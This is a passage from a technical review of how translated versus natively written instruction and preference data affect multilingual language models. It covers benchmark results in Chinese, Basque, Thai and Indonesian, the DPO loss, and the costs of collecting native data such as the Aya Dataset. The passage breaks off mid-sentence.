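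Kunz (2025), in *A Diagnostic Benchmark for Sweden-Related Factual Knowledge*, describes a natively written alternative. Two student assistants wrote 1,293 questions about guests of a popular Swedish radio programme and about sports events. One question asks what brand of bicycle Stig Johansson rides in Vätternrundan, a long-distance cycling race. On the Swedish questions, the original Llama 3 scored 19.9 per cent and a version that AI Sweden trained further on Scandinavian text scored 23.1 per cent, so the benchmark detects knowledge that Swedish text adds. But the scoring can miss errors because it measures how much of the reference answer a response contains. The original Llama 3 got credit for correctly calling Sven-Göran Eriksson a football coach, although it then made mistakes about his teams.

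Pre-training results also depend on the test. In *MultiSynt/MT*, models trained on translated text scored higher on standard benchmarks, but those trained on native Norwegian text did better on idioms and on quiz questions from Norwegian public broadcasters throughout training. The paper recommends using translated benchmarks together with native ones.

### Translation defects or missing native content

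Translated examples may harm a model because they are badly translated or because their content comes from English. To separate these causes, Chen and colleagues translated the native Chinese examples into English and back. These round-trip examples have translation defects but keep the original subjects and tasks.

Let N be the score after native training, R the score after training on the round-trip data, and T the score after training on examples translated from English. The total gap is then

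N − T = (N − R) + (R − T).

The difference in score between native and round-trip training measures the effect of translation defects, and the difference between round-trip training and training on translated English examples measures the effect of missing native content. With Google Translate, Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.3 per cent on CMMLU after native training, 70.5 after round-trip training and 67.6 after training on translated English examples. Translation defects therefore account for 1.8 of the 4.7 points lost, and missing native content accounts for 2.9.

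The same calculation for the five larger models gives the following losses on CMMLU, in percentage points.

| Base model | Google: defects | Google: missing content | Command R: defects | Command R: missing content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.3 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.7 | 4.8 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 1.8 | 2.9 | 3.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.3 |

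Missing content accounts for most of the loss in nine of the ten cases. The exception is Qwen1.5-7B with Command R, where nearly all the loss is associated with translation defects. The split for any one model therefore depends heavily on the translation system, but the overall pattern supports the researchers' view that content matters more on this test.

The round-trip examples were translated twice and the English ones only once, so the comparison probably makes translation defects look somewhat more harmful than they were and missing content less important. On the other hand, "missing content" includes every other difference between the Chinese authors' examples and the English ones, such as answer length. CMMLU also consists of multiple-choice questions, so its scores are a poor measure of fluency, which can get much worse without lowering them.

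The method gave no clear answer for Russian. On TyDi QA, round-trip training did better than training on translated English examples for four of the five larger models when Google Translate was the translator, but for only two when it was Command R. For Qwen1.5-14B with Google Translate, the estimated effect of missing native content is minus 1.4 points, which would mean that Russian content did harm, but with 423 training examples this is more likely to be noise. Chen and colleagues report no round-trip results for XQuAD or the open questions, so the causes of the largest gaps remain unknown.

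### Lower learning rates and multilingual training

Few developers can replace translated data with native data, so Chen and colleagues looked for ways to limit the harm. They first lowered the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model, from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁶. Earlier research had found that English-trained models followed instructions better in other languages when the learning rate was low. At a low rate, a model might learn the form of a good answer without absorbing much of the translated content.

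The lower rate closed the gap on CMMLU, where Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.0 per cent with native data and 71.9 with either translated set. But such similar scores may mean that the training hardly changed the model. On translated MMLU, all three versions of Llama 2 scored exactly 35.8. On TyDi QA, the lower rate closed the gap for Qwen1.5-14B by making all three versions worse. They scored around 25 points, while the lowest score at the higher rate was 32.1. For Llama 2 and Gemma 7B, however, the lower rate closed the gap and raised TyDi QA scores by several points.

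These results also help explain how a few thousand examples can affect scores on an exam in Chinese history or law, even though SFT apparently adds little knowledge. Chen and colleagues do not report scores for the untrained base models, but the scores at the low learning rate are probably close to them. Qwen1.5-7B scored 72.0 on CMMLU at the low rate, 72.3 after full training on native data, and 67.6 after full training on Google's translations. This suggests that the native examples taught the model hardly any new facts, while the translated ones made it worse at using what it had learned in pre-training.

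At the low learning rate, Qwen1.5-14B scored about the same on XQuAD with native data (33.4 per cent) as with the translations (33.6 and 33.5), which contradicts the researchers' statement that a large gap always remained. Compared with the higher rate, the native version lost 3 points, while the translated versions gained 5 and 7. A developer with only translated data would therefore have benefited from the lower rate here. The researchers do not report low-rate results for the open questions.

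The other remedy was to train on several languages at once, which might keep a model from adapting too closely to the flaws of one dataset. The researchers added Arabic, German, Finnish, Irish and Hindi to the original three languages and used 241 examples from each, or 1,928 in total. On CMMLU, this reduced the gap between native and translated data from 4–5 points to 1.2 for Qwen1.5-7B, and put translated data slightly ahead for Gemma 7B. The mixture had far fewer Chinese examples than the single-language data, so this reduction may have helped as much as the variety of languages.

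Multilingual training did not close the gap between native and translated data on XQuAD for the larger Qwen models. Qwen1.5-14B rose from 36.5 to 45.6 per cent with native data, while the versions trained on translated data reached only 30.8 and 32.2. Its gap also widened on the translated open questions. Llama 2's gap on those questions closed, but only because its score with native data fell from 171.5 to 121.7.

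### Translated instructions with native Basque text

Later studies use newer models and human judges, but some lack a native training set. Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, found no public instruction data in Basque. They generated 4 million English examples with the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1, but used only 1 million because this gave better results overall. They then translated examples from the same source into Basque with a Llama 3.1 base model they had trained on Basque text. The study can therefore compare English instructions with translated Basque ones, but it can't compare either with instructions originally written in Basque.

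Sainz and colleagues built 17 models with 8 billion parameters from different combinations of starting model, instructions and plain Basque text. For two weeks, about 1,680 Basque speakers wrote prompts and compared pairs of answers, once for content and once for language. The researchers used the 12,890 judgements to score each model with the Bradley–Terry method, which estimates strengths from paired contests.

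The table shows the original instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 and three versions trained further on Basque text, each with a different set of instructions.

| Measure | Original | English instructions | Translated Basque instructions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of nine Basque tests (%) | 50.8 | 62.3 | 61.5 | 62.4 |
| Local knowledge, BertaQA (%) | 45.0 | 65.2 | 66.1 | 65.6 |
| Maths, MGSM (%) | 45.6 | 54.0 | 46.4 | 50.8 |
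| Translated MMLU (%) | 50.4 | 57.0 | 53.0 | 56.3 |
| Human score for content | 766 | 1031 | 1045 | 1047 |
| Human score for language | 783 | 1036 | 1034 | 1038 |

All three versions were much better than the original, and their human evaluation scores differed by little more than the margins of error. Plain Basque text mattered far more than the language of the instructions. When a model had no Basque instructions, adding the text raised test scores by up to 12 points and human evaluation scores by more than 300.

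The speakers did not rate the language of the model trained on translated instructions any lower than that of the model trained on English instructions. This is more reassuring than the Swedish experiments, in which translated conversations weakened the preference for idiomatic phrasing. Native text in the Basque models' training run may have counteracted the translations. But the test was also less sensitive to translationese, because readers rarely notice it in single answers and the comparison model had not been trained on native Basque instructions.

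The Basque results support Chen and colleagues on the choice of tests. Human preferences correlated strongly with average scores on the Basque tests (rank correlation above 0.80), and most strongly with scores on the tests that Basque researchers had built natively, on subjects such as local culture, trivia and language proficiency. The results fit less well with the idea that translated training data inflates a model's scores on translated tests, because translated instructions gave lower scores than English ones on both MGSM and MMLU. Translation may have damaged the maths examples, or English examples may have better preserved abilities that the model already had.

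### Replacing half the translated data in Thai

*WangchanThaiInstruct* (Limkonchotiwat, Tuchinda and colleagues, 2025) presents 28,098 training and 6,916 test examples that Thai speakers wrote about law, finance, medicine and retail. The researchers compared models trained on Thai translations of Alpaca or Dolly with models trained on the same number of examples, half translated and half native. For instance, they trained one copy of a model on 10,000 translated Alpaca examples and another on 5,000 of those and 5,000 native ones.

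Limkonchotiwat and colleagues made 42 comparisons for each base model. The half-native mixture did better in 31 with Llama 3.1, 41 with Gemma 2 and 28 with SEA-LION, a model for Southeast Asian languages. They conclude that native data are better regardless of size.

However, many of these wins came from the researchers' own test set. Native data improved every score on that set, which came from the same annotation project as the native training data and had similar subjects and formats. If the comparisons used the seven measures in the study's main table, three of which come from this test set, then it accounts for 18 of each model's wins. On the other tests, that would leave 13 wins out of 24 for Llama 3.1, 23 for Gemma 2 and 10 for SEA-LION, a clear advantage only for Gemma. A test may favour training data from the same annotation project, just as a translated test may favour translated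 training data.

The other tests included a Thai leaderboard that the researchers describe as translated and free of cultural content. Llama and Gemma mostly did better with native data on its language-understanding tasks, but results on translation and text generation were mixed. This only partly matches the findings of Chen and colleagues, who saw the clearest advantage for native data on XQuAD, where a model must write its answer.

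A second experiment added all the native examples to the full translated datasets, so those models had more data as well as different data. The gain could be very large on the Thai test set, where adding the native examples to Alpaca raised Gemma's accuracy from 14.4 to 55.9 per cent. But some of the baselines are doubtful. After training on Dolly alone, Llama and Gemma have identical scores on all three measures of the Thai test set, which looks like a copying mistake.

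The ratings in the Thai study also come from a language model, GPT-4.1. Their agreement with human rankings of 1,200 samples was only 0.13 by Kendall's τ, which is 0 for no relation and 1 for identical rankings. If we ignore ties, GPT-4.1 and the human raters put about 56 per cent of pairs in the same order. GPT-4.1 picked the humans' favourite output 48.7 per cent of the time. The accuracy scores and the consistent direction of the results therefore deserve more weight than small differences in ratings.

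The Thai study has no round-trip condition, in which the native examples would be translated into another language and back. These examples added Thai law and specialist medical questions as well as natural Thai, so translated versions of them might have helped almost as much.

### Changing the content without native writers

Mora and colleagues separated wording from content differently. They trained separate copies of a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model on their translated prompts, on versions that Gemma 3 had rewritten to sound more natural, and on versions that it had further adapted to local culture. These prompts supplied about half of the roughly 590,000 examples in each training mixture, and the rest were the same in every mixture.

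On Global-MMLU, a translated exam, the model scored 52.5 per cent with plain translations, 53.1 with natural wording and 57.9 with cultural adaptation. This seems consistent with Chen and colleagues' view that content matters more than wording. But on Include44, which uses local exams in the target languages, the gain from adaptation was smaller, from 46.9 to 50.8. The largest gain was in maths, from 56.5 to 66.0. Local knowledge can hardly help a model with school arithmetic, so the adaptation must have changed something else as well. For example, the adapted prompts were longer, and Gemma had revised them one more time.

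Again, natural wording made almost no difference in exams but did affect open-ended writing. On creative writing prompts, a judge model preferred the answers of the version trained on natural prompts to those of the version trained on plain translations in 63.8 per cent of comparisons.

The largest recent experiment also has no natively written set. Sant and colleagues trained four models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on three versions of the data in each of 50 languages, for a total of 600 training runs. Each run used 50,760 examples, and all other settings stayed the same within a language. The experiment is well suited to showing what happens when translation breaks a task, as it does with instructions that a program can check. It cannot show what Latvian or Basque authors would have contributed, because all three versions derive from Alpaca.

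### Chance differences between training runs

Many of these comparisons rest on one training run per condition, although two runs on the same data can give different scores. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) measured this variation in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* for a model trained to reason in Greek. They trained it three times, changing only the random seed, which determines the order of the examples and the initial values of the added weights. The average scores on their Greek tests were 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4. The 7.7-point gap between the highest and lowest scores was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured.

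They also calculated how many runs a reliable comparison would need. With a standard deviation σ between runs, detecting a true difference Δ takes about

n = 2 × ((1.96 + 1.28) × σ / Δ)²

runs for each condition, if the researcher wants a 90 per cent chance of finding the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. In the Greek study σ was 4.4 points, so a difference of 6.3 points needs about 11 runs and one of 3.2 points about 40. The 2.9 points that go with missing Chinese content for Qwen1.5-7B would need almost 50.

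The variation in Chen and colleagues' multiple-choice tests was probably much smaller. In the Greek study, the bad run scored poorly largely because the model did worse on logic questions and failed to give its answer in the requested format 41 per cent of the time. CMMLU requires no long answer, and all eight models scored higher with native training, which would be unlikely if only the random seed were responsible. But all eight learned from the same 3,944 native Chinese examples and the same sample of English ones. If that English sample was unusually poor, it would have lowered every model's scores. Repeating the runs with new seeds would not reveal this, but using a new sample of English examples would.

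## Translated preference pairs and native-speaker judgements

Unlike instruction data, preference data includes a label marking which answer is preferred, and that label may no longer fit after translation. The label can be wrong even for a perfect translation, if speakers of the target language would have chosen the other answer.

### How a label becomes a training signal

Developers usually train reward models with the Bradley–Terry formula, which turns two scores into a probability. Let x be the prompt, y_w the preferred answer (the winner), y_l the other answer (the loser) and r(x, y) the score of an answer y. The probability that a reader prefers y_w is

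P(y_w ≻ y_l | x) = exp(r(x, y_w)) / [exp(r(x, y_w)) + exp(r(x, y_l))] = σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)).

The symbol ≻ means "is preferred to", and σ(z) is 1/(1 + exp(−z)). The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Its negative logarithm is the reward-model loss introduced earlier.

DPO, which Guo and colleagues used against the English accent in Chinese, applies the same formula to the assistant model itself. Its score for an answer is β log(π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), known as the implicit reward. Here π_θ(y | x) is the probability of the answer under the model in training, and π_ref(y | x) is its probability under a reference model, usually a frozen copy from before preference training. The positive number β sets how much a change in probability counts. The loss for one pair is

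L = −log σ(β log [π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)] − β log [π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)]).

At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable relative to the other. With β = 0.1, a difference of 0.6 in implicit reward means the odds between the two answers have changed by a factor of about 400. Over an answer of 100 tokens, this is a change of only about 6 per cent per token.

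DPO should affect fluency differently from SFT, which makes every phrase of a translated answer more probable. If both answers in a preference pair are equally stilted, the changes for the phrases they share largely cancel, and the model learns mainly from what differs, such as a factual mistake in one of them. In principle, translated pairs should therefore damage fluency less than translated instruction data. But they can't improve it much either, because they rarely pair a preferred natural phrase with a rejected literal one. *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) adds an SFT term for the preferred answer to DPO, using answers that come directly from a model in the target language. If the answers were translated, this term would also make their stilted phrases more probable.

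### What an inherited label assumes

Developers who keep the English label for a translated preference pair assume that the better answer in English is still the better one after translation. This can be true even if translation makes both answers worse.

An invented example shows how this can fail. A request for a thank-you note gets two answers, one in rhyme and one in plain prose. English readers like the rhyme, so the rhyming note scores 1.2 and the plain one 0.6. Translation into German destroys the rhyme, which lowers the rhyming note's score by 0.9, while the plain note loses only 0.2. The plain note now scores higher, at 0.4 against 0.3.

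| Version | Score of rhyming note | Score of plain note | Probability that a reader prefers the rhyming note |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.65 |
| German translation | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.48 |

German readers would now slightly prefer the plain note, but the label still marks the other as better. If both notes had lost 0.9 points in translation, the probability would have stayed at 0.65. Bad translation therefore makes a label wrong only when the better answer loses more than the worse one, by a margin larger than its original lead. The pairs most at risk are those with a small lead or a lead that depends on rhyme, humour or tone. A correct solution to a maths problem should stay ahead of an incorrect one in almost any translation.

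Suppose many German readers judged such a pair afresh and a share p of them chose the rhyming note. The average loss would be lowest at a score difference of log(p / (1 − p)), which is −0.1 in this example. The inherited label has the same effect as p = 1, where every reader chooses the rhyming note, so the loss keeps falling as the difference grows. Training therefore pushes the score of the note with the broken rhyme well above that of the plain note.

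The harm from wrong labels depends on where they occur. If 15 per cent of labels were wrong at random, a reward model could still learn the right order for pairs on which readers agree. The errors would only limit the typical score difference to about log(0.85 / 0.15), or 1.7. Errors concentrated in one kind of answer do more harm. If most labels on jokes are wrong, the model learns the wrong preference about jokes, and more data translated in the same way would not correct it.

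The order can also change because speakers value different things. For example, an Iranian taxi driver may politely offer a free ride under *taarof*. English-speaking labellers might well prefer an answer in which the passenger thanks him warmly to one in which the passenger insists on paying. Even if both answers were translated perfectly into Persian, that label would be wrong for most Iranians. In the formula, English and Persian speakers have different score functions r, so a Persian speaker has to judge the pair again.

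### How often native speakers disagree with the label

In *M-REWARDBENCH*, Gureja, Miranda and colleagues (2024) compared preference labels carried over from English with new judgements. They started with the 2,985 human-validated pairs in RewardBench, an English test of reward models, machine-translated them into 23 languages with Google Translate, and kept the original labels. After filtering, about 2,870 pairs on chat, safety and reasoning remained in each language. Native speakers of three languages then chose the better answer in each of a sample of pairs, with the two answers shown in random order.

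| Language | Agreement with the English label before filtering (%) | After filtering and corrections (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 84.1 | 94.2 |
| Indonesian | 86.7 | 95.3 |
| Spanish | 80.0 | 98.0 |

Before filtering, between 13 and 20 per cent of the labels differed from the native speaker's choice. The filter removed prompts that depend on English, such as a request for two rhymes for "moon", and programming tasks that the translation system could not handle. Removing these presumably explains some of the improvement. But the researchers also discussed disagreements with the annotators and changed some of the labels afterwards, so the later figures are not an independent check.

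The earlier figures may exaggerate the effect of translation. Gureja and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to safety examples in which an annotator preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal, and regard these choices as annotation errors. English speakers might have made the same choices, but the study has no comparable figure for English.

The published Indonesian examples need the same caution. In one, a user asks for the best way to "destroy" an opponent at chess. One answer gives strategy advice, and the other refuses to help harm anyone, "physically or metaphorically" (translated from the Indonesian). Another user asks about the effects of taking many sleeping pills, and a third asks about herbal remedies for anxiety. In both cases, one of the answers is a refusal. People disagree about how careful an assistant should be with such questions in English too, so these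 cases are weak evidence that Indonesians have different values.

### Translation quality and the accuracy of reward models

Gureja and colleagues also tested reward models on two versions of their benchmark, one translated by NLLB 3.3B, an open translation model, and one by Google Translate, which they consider the better system. Reward models chose the labelled answer 1 to 3 per cent more often in Google's version. The best score was 83.5 per cent with Google's translations and 81.2 per cent with NLLB's.

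There are two possible reasons for this difference. A poor translation may make it harder for a reward model to recognise the better answer. Or it may damage the preferred answer so much that the other is now better, and a reward model that correctly chooses the other is marked wrong. The benchmark cannot distinguish these cases because its labels are carried over from the original pairs and assumed to be correct. Either way, anyone training on translated pairs has reason to use the better translation system.

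Results by category support the idea that labels based on correctness are the most likely to remain valid after translation. Compared with English, the accuracy of the ten best reward models fell by an average of 6.2 points on chat and 2.3 points on reasoning. But the labels can't explain most of the loss on chat, because GPT-4 Turbo lost only 1.6 points on the same labelled pairs where two reward models lost more than 20. The weaker models were evidently poor at judging text in languages other than English.

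Another part of the benchmark suggests that a strong model asked to judge the translated pairs again would miss many smaller defects. Gureja and colleagues gave reward models two translations of the same text, both rated by human translators. When one was the best of five and the other the worst, GPT-4o picked the better German translation in 95 per cent of cases. When the ratings were closer, it did so in 61 per cent, and the best model tested did so in 69 per cent. Random choice would give 50 per cent. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones may well do better.

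### Translating answers into English before scoring them

A developer can also translate a model's answers into English and judge the translations, as Lai and colleagues did for Okapi. The resulting preference labels are new, but they apply to the English translations rather than the original answers.

Yang and colleagues compared this approach with two alternatives that don't translate the answers. They started from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that had been trained with SFT and then DPO on English preferences. They translated 3,000 English prompts into Spanish, Russian, German and French, and had the model write ten answers to each prompt in each language. They then scored the answers using the model's implicit reward, which required no new labels, and paired the highest- and lowest-scoring answers as preference data for further training.

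The researchers tested three ways to score a German answer. The first used the German prompt, and the second used the English prompt with an added request to answer in German. In the third, the language model translated the answer into English, and the researchers scored the translation with the English prompt. They trained one copy of the model with each method and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each copy won, corrected for GPT-4's bias towards long answers.

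| Language | Before this training | Answer translated into English | Original answer, prompt in the same language | Original answer, English prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 11.3 | 8.7 | 12.6 | 14.5 |
| Russian | 11.1 | 7.4 | 11.5 | 16.0 |
| German | 10.2 | 6.1 | 10.1 | 14.5 |
| French | 11.6 | 7.1 | 15.7 | 17.1 |

Scoring the translations lowered the model's length-corrected scores in all four languages. The losses were much smaller without the correction. The uncorrected Spanish score rose only from 12.4 to 12.6 per cent, and the other three fell by between 0.5 and 1.8 points. The model's average answer had grown from about 1,700 to 2,200 characters, but it did not win more often.

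The researchers also had GPT-4o check 100 pairs per language. It agreed with the scores of the translated answers in 46 to 48 per cent of cases. It agreed with the scores of the original answers in 54 to 57 per cent of cases when the prompt was in the same language and 61 to 69 per cent when it was in English. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 10 points, so the scores of the translated answers were no better than chance. The pairs came from the method with the English prompt, which may have favoured that method somewhat.

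Yang and colleagues suspect that translation distorts the meaning of the answers. The implicit reward also depends on the probability of the exact wording, which in a translation is partly the translator's. As in Okapi, translation may also hide clumsy phrasing, and it could even hide that the model had wrongly answered in English. But Okapi used ChatGPT as its judge rather than an implicit reward, so these results do not show that its labels were equally bad.

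After two rounds of the method with the English prompt, the average score across English and the other four languages had risen from 12.3 to 18.2 per cent on the researchers' own measure. In a separate experiment on languages with less text, the uncorrected score rose from 4.4 to 14.1 per cent in Bengali and from 3.4 to 6.3 per cent in Swahili. However, the preferences come from English data, and GPT-4 judged the results. A German reader who dislikes what English readers like would not benefit from a more accurate transfer of English preferences. Yang and colleagues leave cultural differences to later work.

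### Translations as the rejected answers

Translated answers can be useful as examples for a model to learn to avoid. *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages* attributes some of the poor results of earlier preference training to translation, and describes a 2024 attempt to build preference pairs that steer a model away from translationese.

The researchers used NLLB to translate about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a collection of users' conversations with ChatGPT, into 22 languages. For each prompt, Command R+, a multilingual model from Cohere, generated one answer directly in the target language. Command, an older Cohere model mainly proficient in English, generated the other in English, and the researchers translated it. Cohere's reward model ranked the translated answer lower in 91 per cent of cases. No native speaker took part, although the reward model's rankings matched GPT-4 Turbo's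 on 87.3 per cent of a sample of pairs across the 23 languages, including English.

The team trained Aya 23, a model with 8 billion parameters, on these pairs. After DPO on 50,000 pairs, the model won 43.3 per cent of comparisons with the original Aya 23 if the pairs were all in English and 47.0 per cent if they covered all 23 languages, with the rest being losses or ties. An on-policy method raised the win rate to as much as 54.4 per cent. Preference data in more languages helped, but these comparisons don't show whether the translated answers did, because the team varied the number of languages but not how it built the pairs.

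The two answers in each pair also come from different models, so besides translation they may differ in facts, length, layout and how closely they follow the prompt. A single label covers all of these differences. A model trained on the pairs therefore learns Command R+'s overall style, and if the reward model scores long answers higher, it also learns to write longer ones. The English pairs could help to separate these effects, since neither answer in them is a translation. If Command also lost 80 per cent of the English comparisons, translation would explain little of the 91 per cent. The pairs may also teach a model to avoid the cruder mistakes typical of NLLB but not the subtler translationese of a strong language model.

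Pairs whose answers have the same content are better suited to teaching a model to write naturally. Guo and colleagues built theirs from human answers and round-trip translations of those answers. *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025) used machine translations that people had corrected. The prompt is a request to translate an English sentence, the preferred answer is the corrected translation, and the rejected answer is the machine's original. In one German pair, the machine left the English word "turncoat" untranslated, and the editor replaced it with *Verräter* (traitor). The two answers are otherwise identical, so a model can learn little from the pair except this correction.

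Such narrow pairs also have disadvantages. They teach a model to translate, which is a different task from answering a German question in German. Some contain no information. In one of Pokharel and colleagues' German examples, the editor found nothing to correct, so the preferred and rejected answers are identical. The two terms in the DPO loss then cancel, and the loss stays at 0.69 whatever the model does.

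DPO also does not always teach a model the intended order. Pokharel and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on 100 pairs for each of eight languages. The model favoured the sentence with "turncoat" by 3.7 points before DPO and still favoured it by 0.3 afterwards. Many other pairs also remained in the wrong order, which led the researchers to propose a modified loss. The small dataset may have been as much of a problem as the method.

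### Indonesian preferences

Native speakers' judgements avoid the assumption behind inherited labels, because the judges read the text the model will learn from. Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) collected such judgements in Indonesian for *INDOPREF*. Native speakers prepared 522 prompts on subjects from mathematics to creative writing. They wrote many from scratch, adapted others from teaching materials and websites, and based some on real articles and essays. Five language models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 8B, answered every prompt.

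Two groups of native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 5 for relevance and for fluency, and chose the best of the five answers. The researchers converted these judgements into 4,099 pairs. They measured agreement between the groups with Krippendorff's alpha, α = 1 − D_o/D_e, where D_o is the observed disagreement and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. It was high for both relevance (0.965) and fluency (0.862), but the annotators were few and came from a fairly narrow section of the population.

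Wiyono and colleagues used the pairs to test 12 models as judges, but did not train a model on them, so they did not measure any gain from training. Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed with the native speakers most often, in 74.3 per cent of pairs, compared with 69.8 per cent for GPT-4.1. When they also translated the judging instructions into Indonesian, GPT-4.1's agreement fell to 63.5 per cent, while Gemini's hardly changed.

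Translation tasks were the hardest for the models to judge. The best model agreed with the native speakers in 60.9 per cent of these pairs, and six of the 12 did worse than chance. Reward models also struggled with German translations of similar quality in *M-REWARDBENCH*. Language models therefore seem least able to replace native speakers in judging how well a translation reads, which a developer would need to check in a translated dataset.

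### Preferences in thirteen languages

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset from NVIDIA with 40,476 samples, of which 8,063 (19.9 per cent) are in 13 languages other than English. Chinese accounts for 30.2 per cent of the multilingual samples and Indonesian for only 2.1 per cent, or about 170 samples. The prompts are real ones from ShareGPT, and the answers come from 17 models.

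The company Translated recruited fluent speakers for the multilingual part. Three to five of them compared the answers in each pair, rated the preferred one from "slightly better" to "much better", and gave a short reason in English. They had to penalise answers in the wrong language and could not use language models. For each pair, the researchers kept the three judgements that agreed most, and they discarded pairs on which even these differed widely. Agreement in the multilingual part was then 0.857 by weighted Cohen's kappa, which runs from 0 for chance to 1 for perfect agreement and counts large disagreements more heavily. Because of the selection, this figure is higher than it would have been for the raw judgements. Agreement in the other parts, after the same selection, was about 0.89.

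Wang and colleagues trained two reward models from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, one on the multilingual part and one on the English parts. They then used each to train a copy of Llama 3.3 as an assistant.

| Measure | English judgements | Multilingual judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Samples collected | 32,413 | 8,063 |
| Reward model accuracy on RM-Bench (%) | 79.9 | 82.4 |
| Easy questions on RM-Bench (%) | 92.1 | 86.5 |
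| Hard questions on RM-Bench (%) | 71.1 | 80.0 |
| Reward model accuracy on JudgeBench (%) | 73.7 | 69.4 |
| Assistant's score on Arena Hard (62.4 before) | 87.0 | 69.8 |
| Assistant's score on MT-Bench (8.29 before) | 9.24 | 8.81 |

The multilingual reward model did better on RM-Bench because length and formatting affected its scores less. In the benchmark's hard questions, the worse answer is the longer or more elaborately formatted one. When both answers were concise, the two reward models were equally accurate, at about 85 per cent. When the researchers replaced the worse answer with a longer version, accuracy fell to 59.8 per cent for the English model and 78.3 per cent for the multilingual one.

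The comparison does not show that speakers of other languages care less about length, because a different company, Scale AI, recruited the annotators for the English parts, which also had different prompts and included programming and science. The annotators for the multilingual part chose cautious ratings such as "slightly better" more often, which may reflect their training or the easier prompts. A preference dataset may therefore reflect the habits of whoever organised the work as well as those of a language community. Combining all the data lowered accuracy on RM-Bench to 78.5 per cent, below either part alone.

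Both assistants improved on general benchmarks, and the English judgements helped more than the multilingual ones. These benchmarks do not measure how well the assistants write Korean or Polish, so they can't show what the multilingual judgements contributed in the languages they cover.

Both datasets are also limited because language models wrote the answers, and native speakers could only choose the better one. If every answer contains an English construction, the preferred answer contains it too. The Polish project described earlier had this problem when preference data with answers from English-trained models brought back English punctuation. People must write at least some of the answers if the data is to teach phrasing that the models never produce.

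### What can be compared

None of these studies trained one copy of a model on native preferences and another on translated ones, so any comparison of the two is indirect. The studies that used translation had no native training set, Wang and colleagues had no translated one, and Wiyono and colleagues did not train a model.

Comparing the scores of existing judges is not a good substitute. GPT-4 Turbo chose the labelled answer in 83.9 per cent of the translated Indonesian pairs in *M-REWARDBENCH*, while the best judge in *INDOPREF*, a newer model, reached 74.3 per cent. This gap does not show that native preferences are harder to predict, because the prompts differ and *INDOPREF* contains many pairs of answers from models of similar quality, which are hard to rank in any language.

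For a direct test, researchers could translate English preference pairs into Indonesian, then train one copy of a model on the inherited labels and another on new labels from native speakers for the same translated answers. Any difference between the copies would be due to the labels. They could train a third copy on native prompts with answers generated in Indonesian and judged by native speakers, and comparing it with the second would show the effect of the text. If Indonesians agree with about 87 per cent of inherited labels, as in the sample that Gureja and colleagues collected, the first two training sets would differ in roughly one label in eight. The effect might be too small to measure with a general mixture of prompts, so the researchers should include many that call for humour, personal advice or polite refusals, where the labels are most likely to change.

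## What native collection costs

A developer who wants native data, whether to train an assistant or to run the missing comparisons, needs speakers of the language who can spend many hours writing or judging examples. The Aya Dataset is one example of such an effort. Cohere For AI, a non-profit research group linked to the company Cohere, released it in February 2024. At the time, it was the largest multilingual instruction dataset that people had written and edited themselves. The project took about a year, and volunteers submitted examples for about eight months of it.

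### Recruiting volunteers

Singh and colleagues invited anyone fluent in a language to take part, whether or not they knew about AI. Six volunteer leads, each responsible for one region (Africa, Asia, Europe or Latin America), looked for "language ambassadors". These were native speakers who recruited and helped contributors in their own language. The project had 84 ambassadors, although some languages had none.

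In the end, 2,997 people from 119 countries registered. The dataset's documentation credits only 2,007 contributors from 110 countries, presumably because many of those who registered submitted nothing.

Small technical decisions affected who could take part. The website at first required an account with Discord, a chat service that few people use in some countries. When the team also allowed Google accounts, registrations from several new countries jumped. The site had to work on phones, since 46 per cent of users opened it in a mobile browser.

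The volunteers received no pay. A leaderboard ranked them by points, a program announced the ten most active each day, and those who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and project clothing. Singh and colleagues believe people took part mainly for the sake of their language and community. Telugu volunteers, for instance, added as many poems as they could find in the Sathakam form, which Telugu schools teach but which is poorly represented in chatbots.

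### Writing, editing and reviewing

Volunteers could write a new prompt and answer, edit an existing example, or review other people's edits. The organisers encouraged them to draw on their own culture, literature, history and region when writing new examples. Volunteers could edit machine translations from 19 existing datasets, other ready-made examples, and other volunteers' work. Editing also showed newcomers what a prompt and an answer should look like. Reviewers rated each edit from 1 (much worse than before) to 5 (much better), and could improve the example further.

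| Origin of the example | Number | Share (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Written from scratch | 138,844 | 68.0 |
| Edited version of another volunteer's example | 43,641 | 21.4 |
| Edited example built from a template | 11,013 | 5.4 |
| Edited machine translation | 7,757 | 3.8 |
| Edited example from xP3, an older multilingual collection | 2,859 | 1.4 |

The dataset's total of 204,114 examples overstates how much native writing it contains. Singh and colleagues kept every example that volunteers wrote from scratch, so the 43,641 edited versions of volunteers' work largely repeat examples already in the dataset. They also kept any edit that changed at least five characters, so a machine translation with one corrected word could be included. For a developer who wants only native text, the dataset has 138,844 examples written from scratch, an average of about 2,100 per language.

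Halfway through the project, the organisers replaced the simple points with a score that took quality into account:

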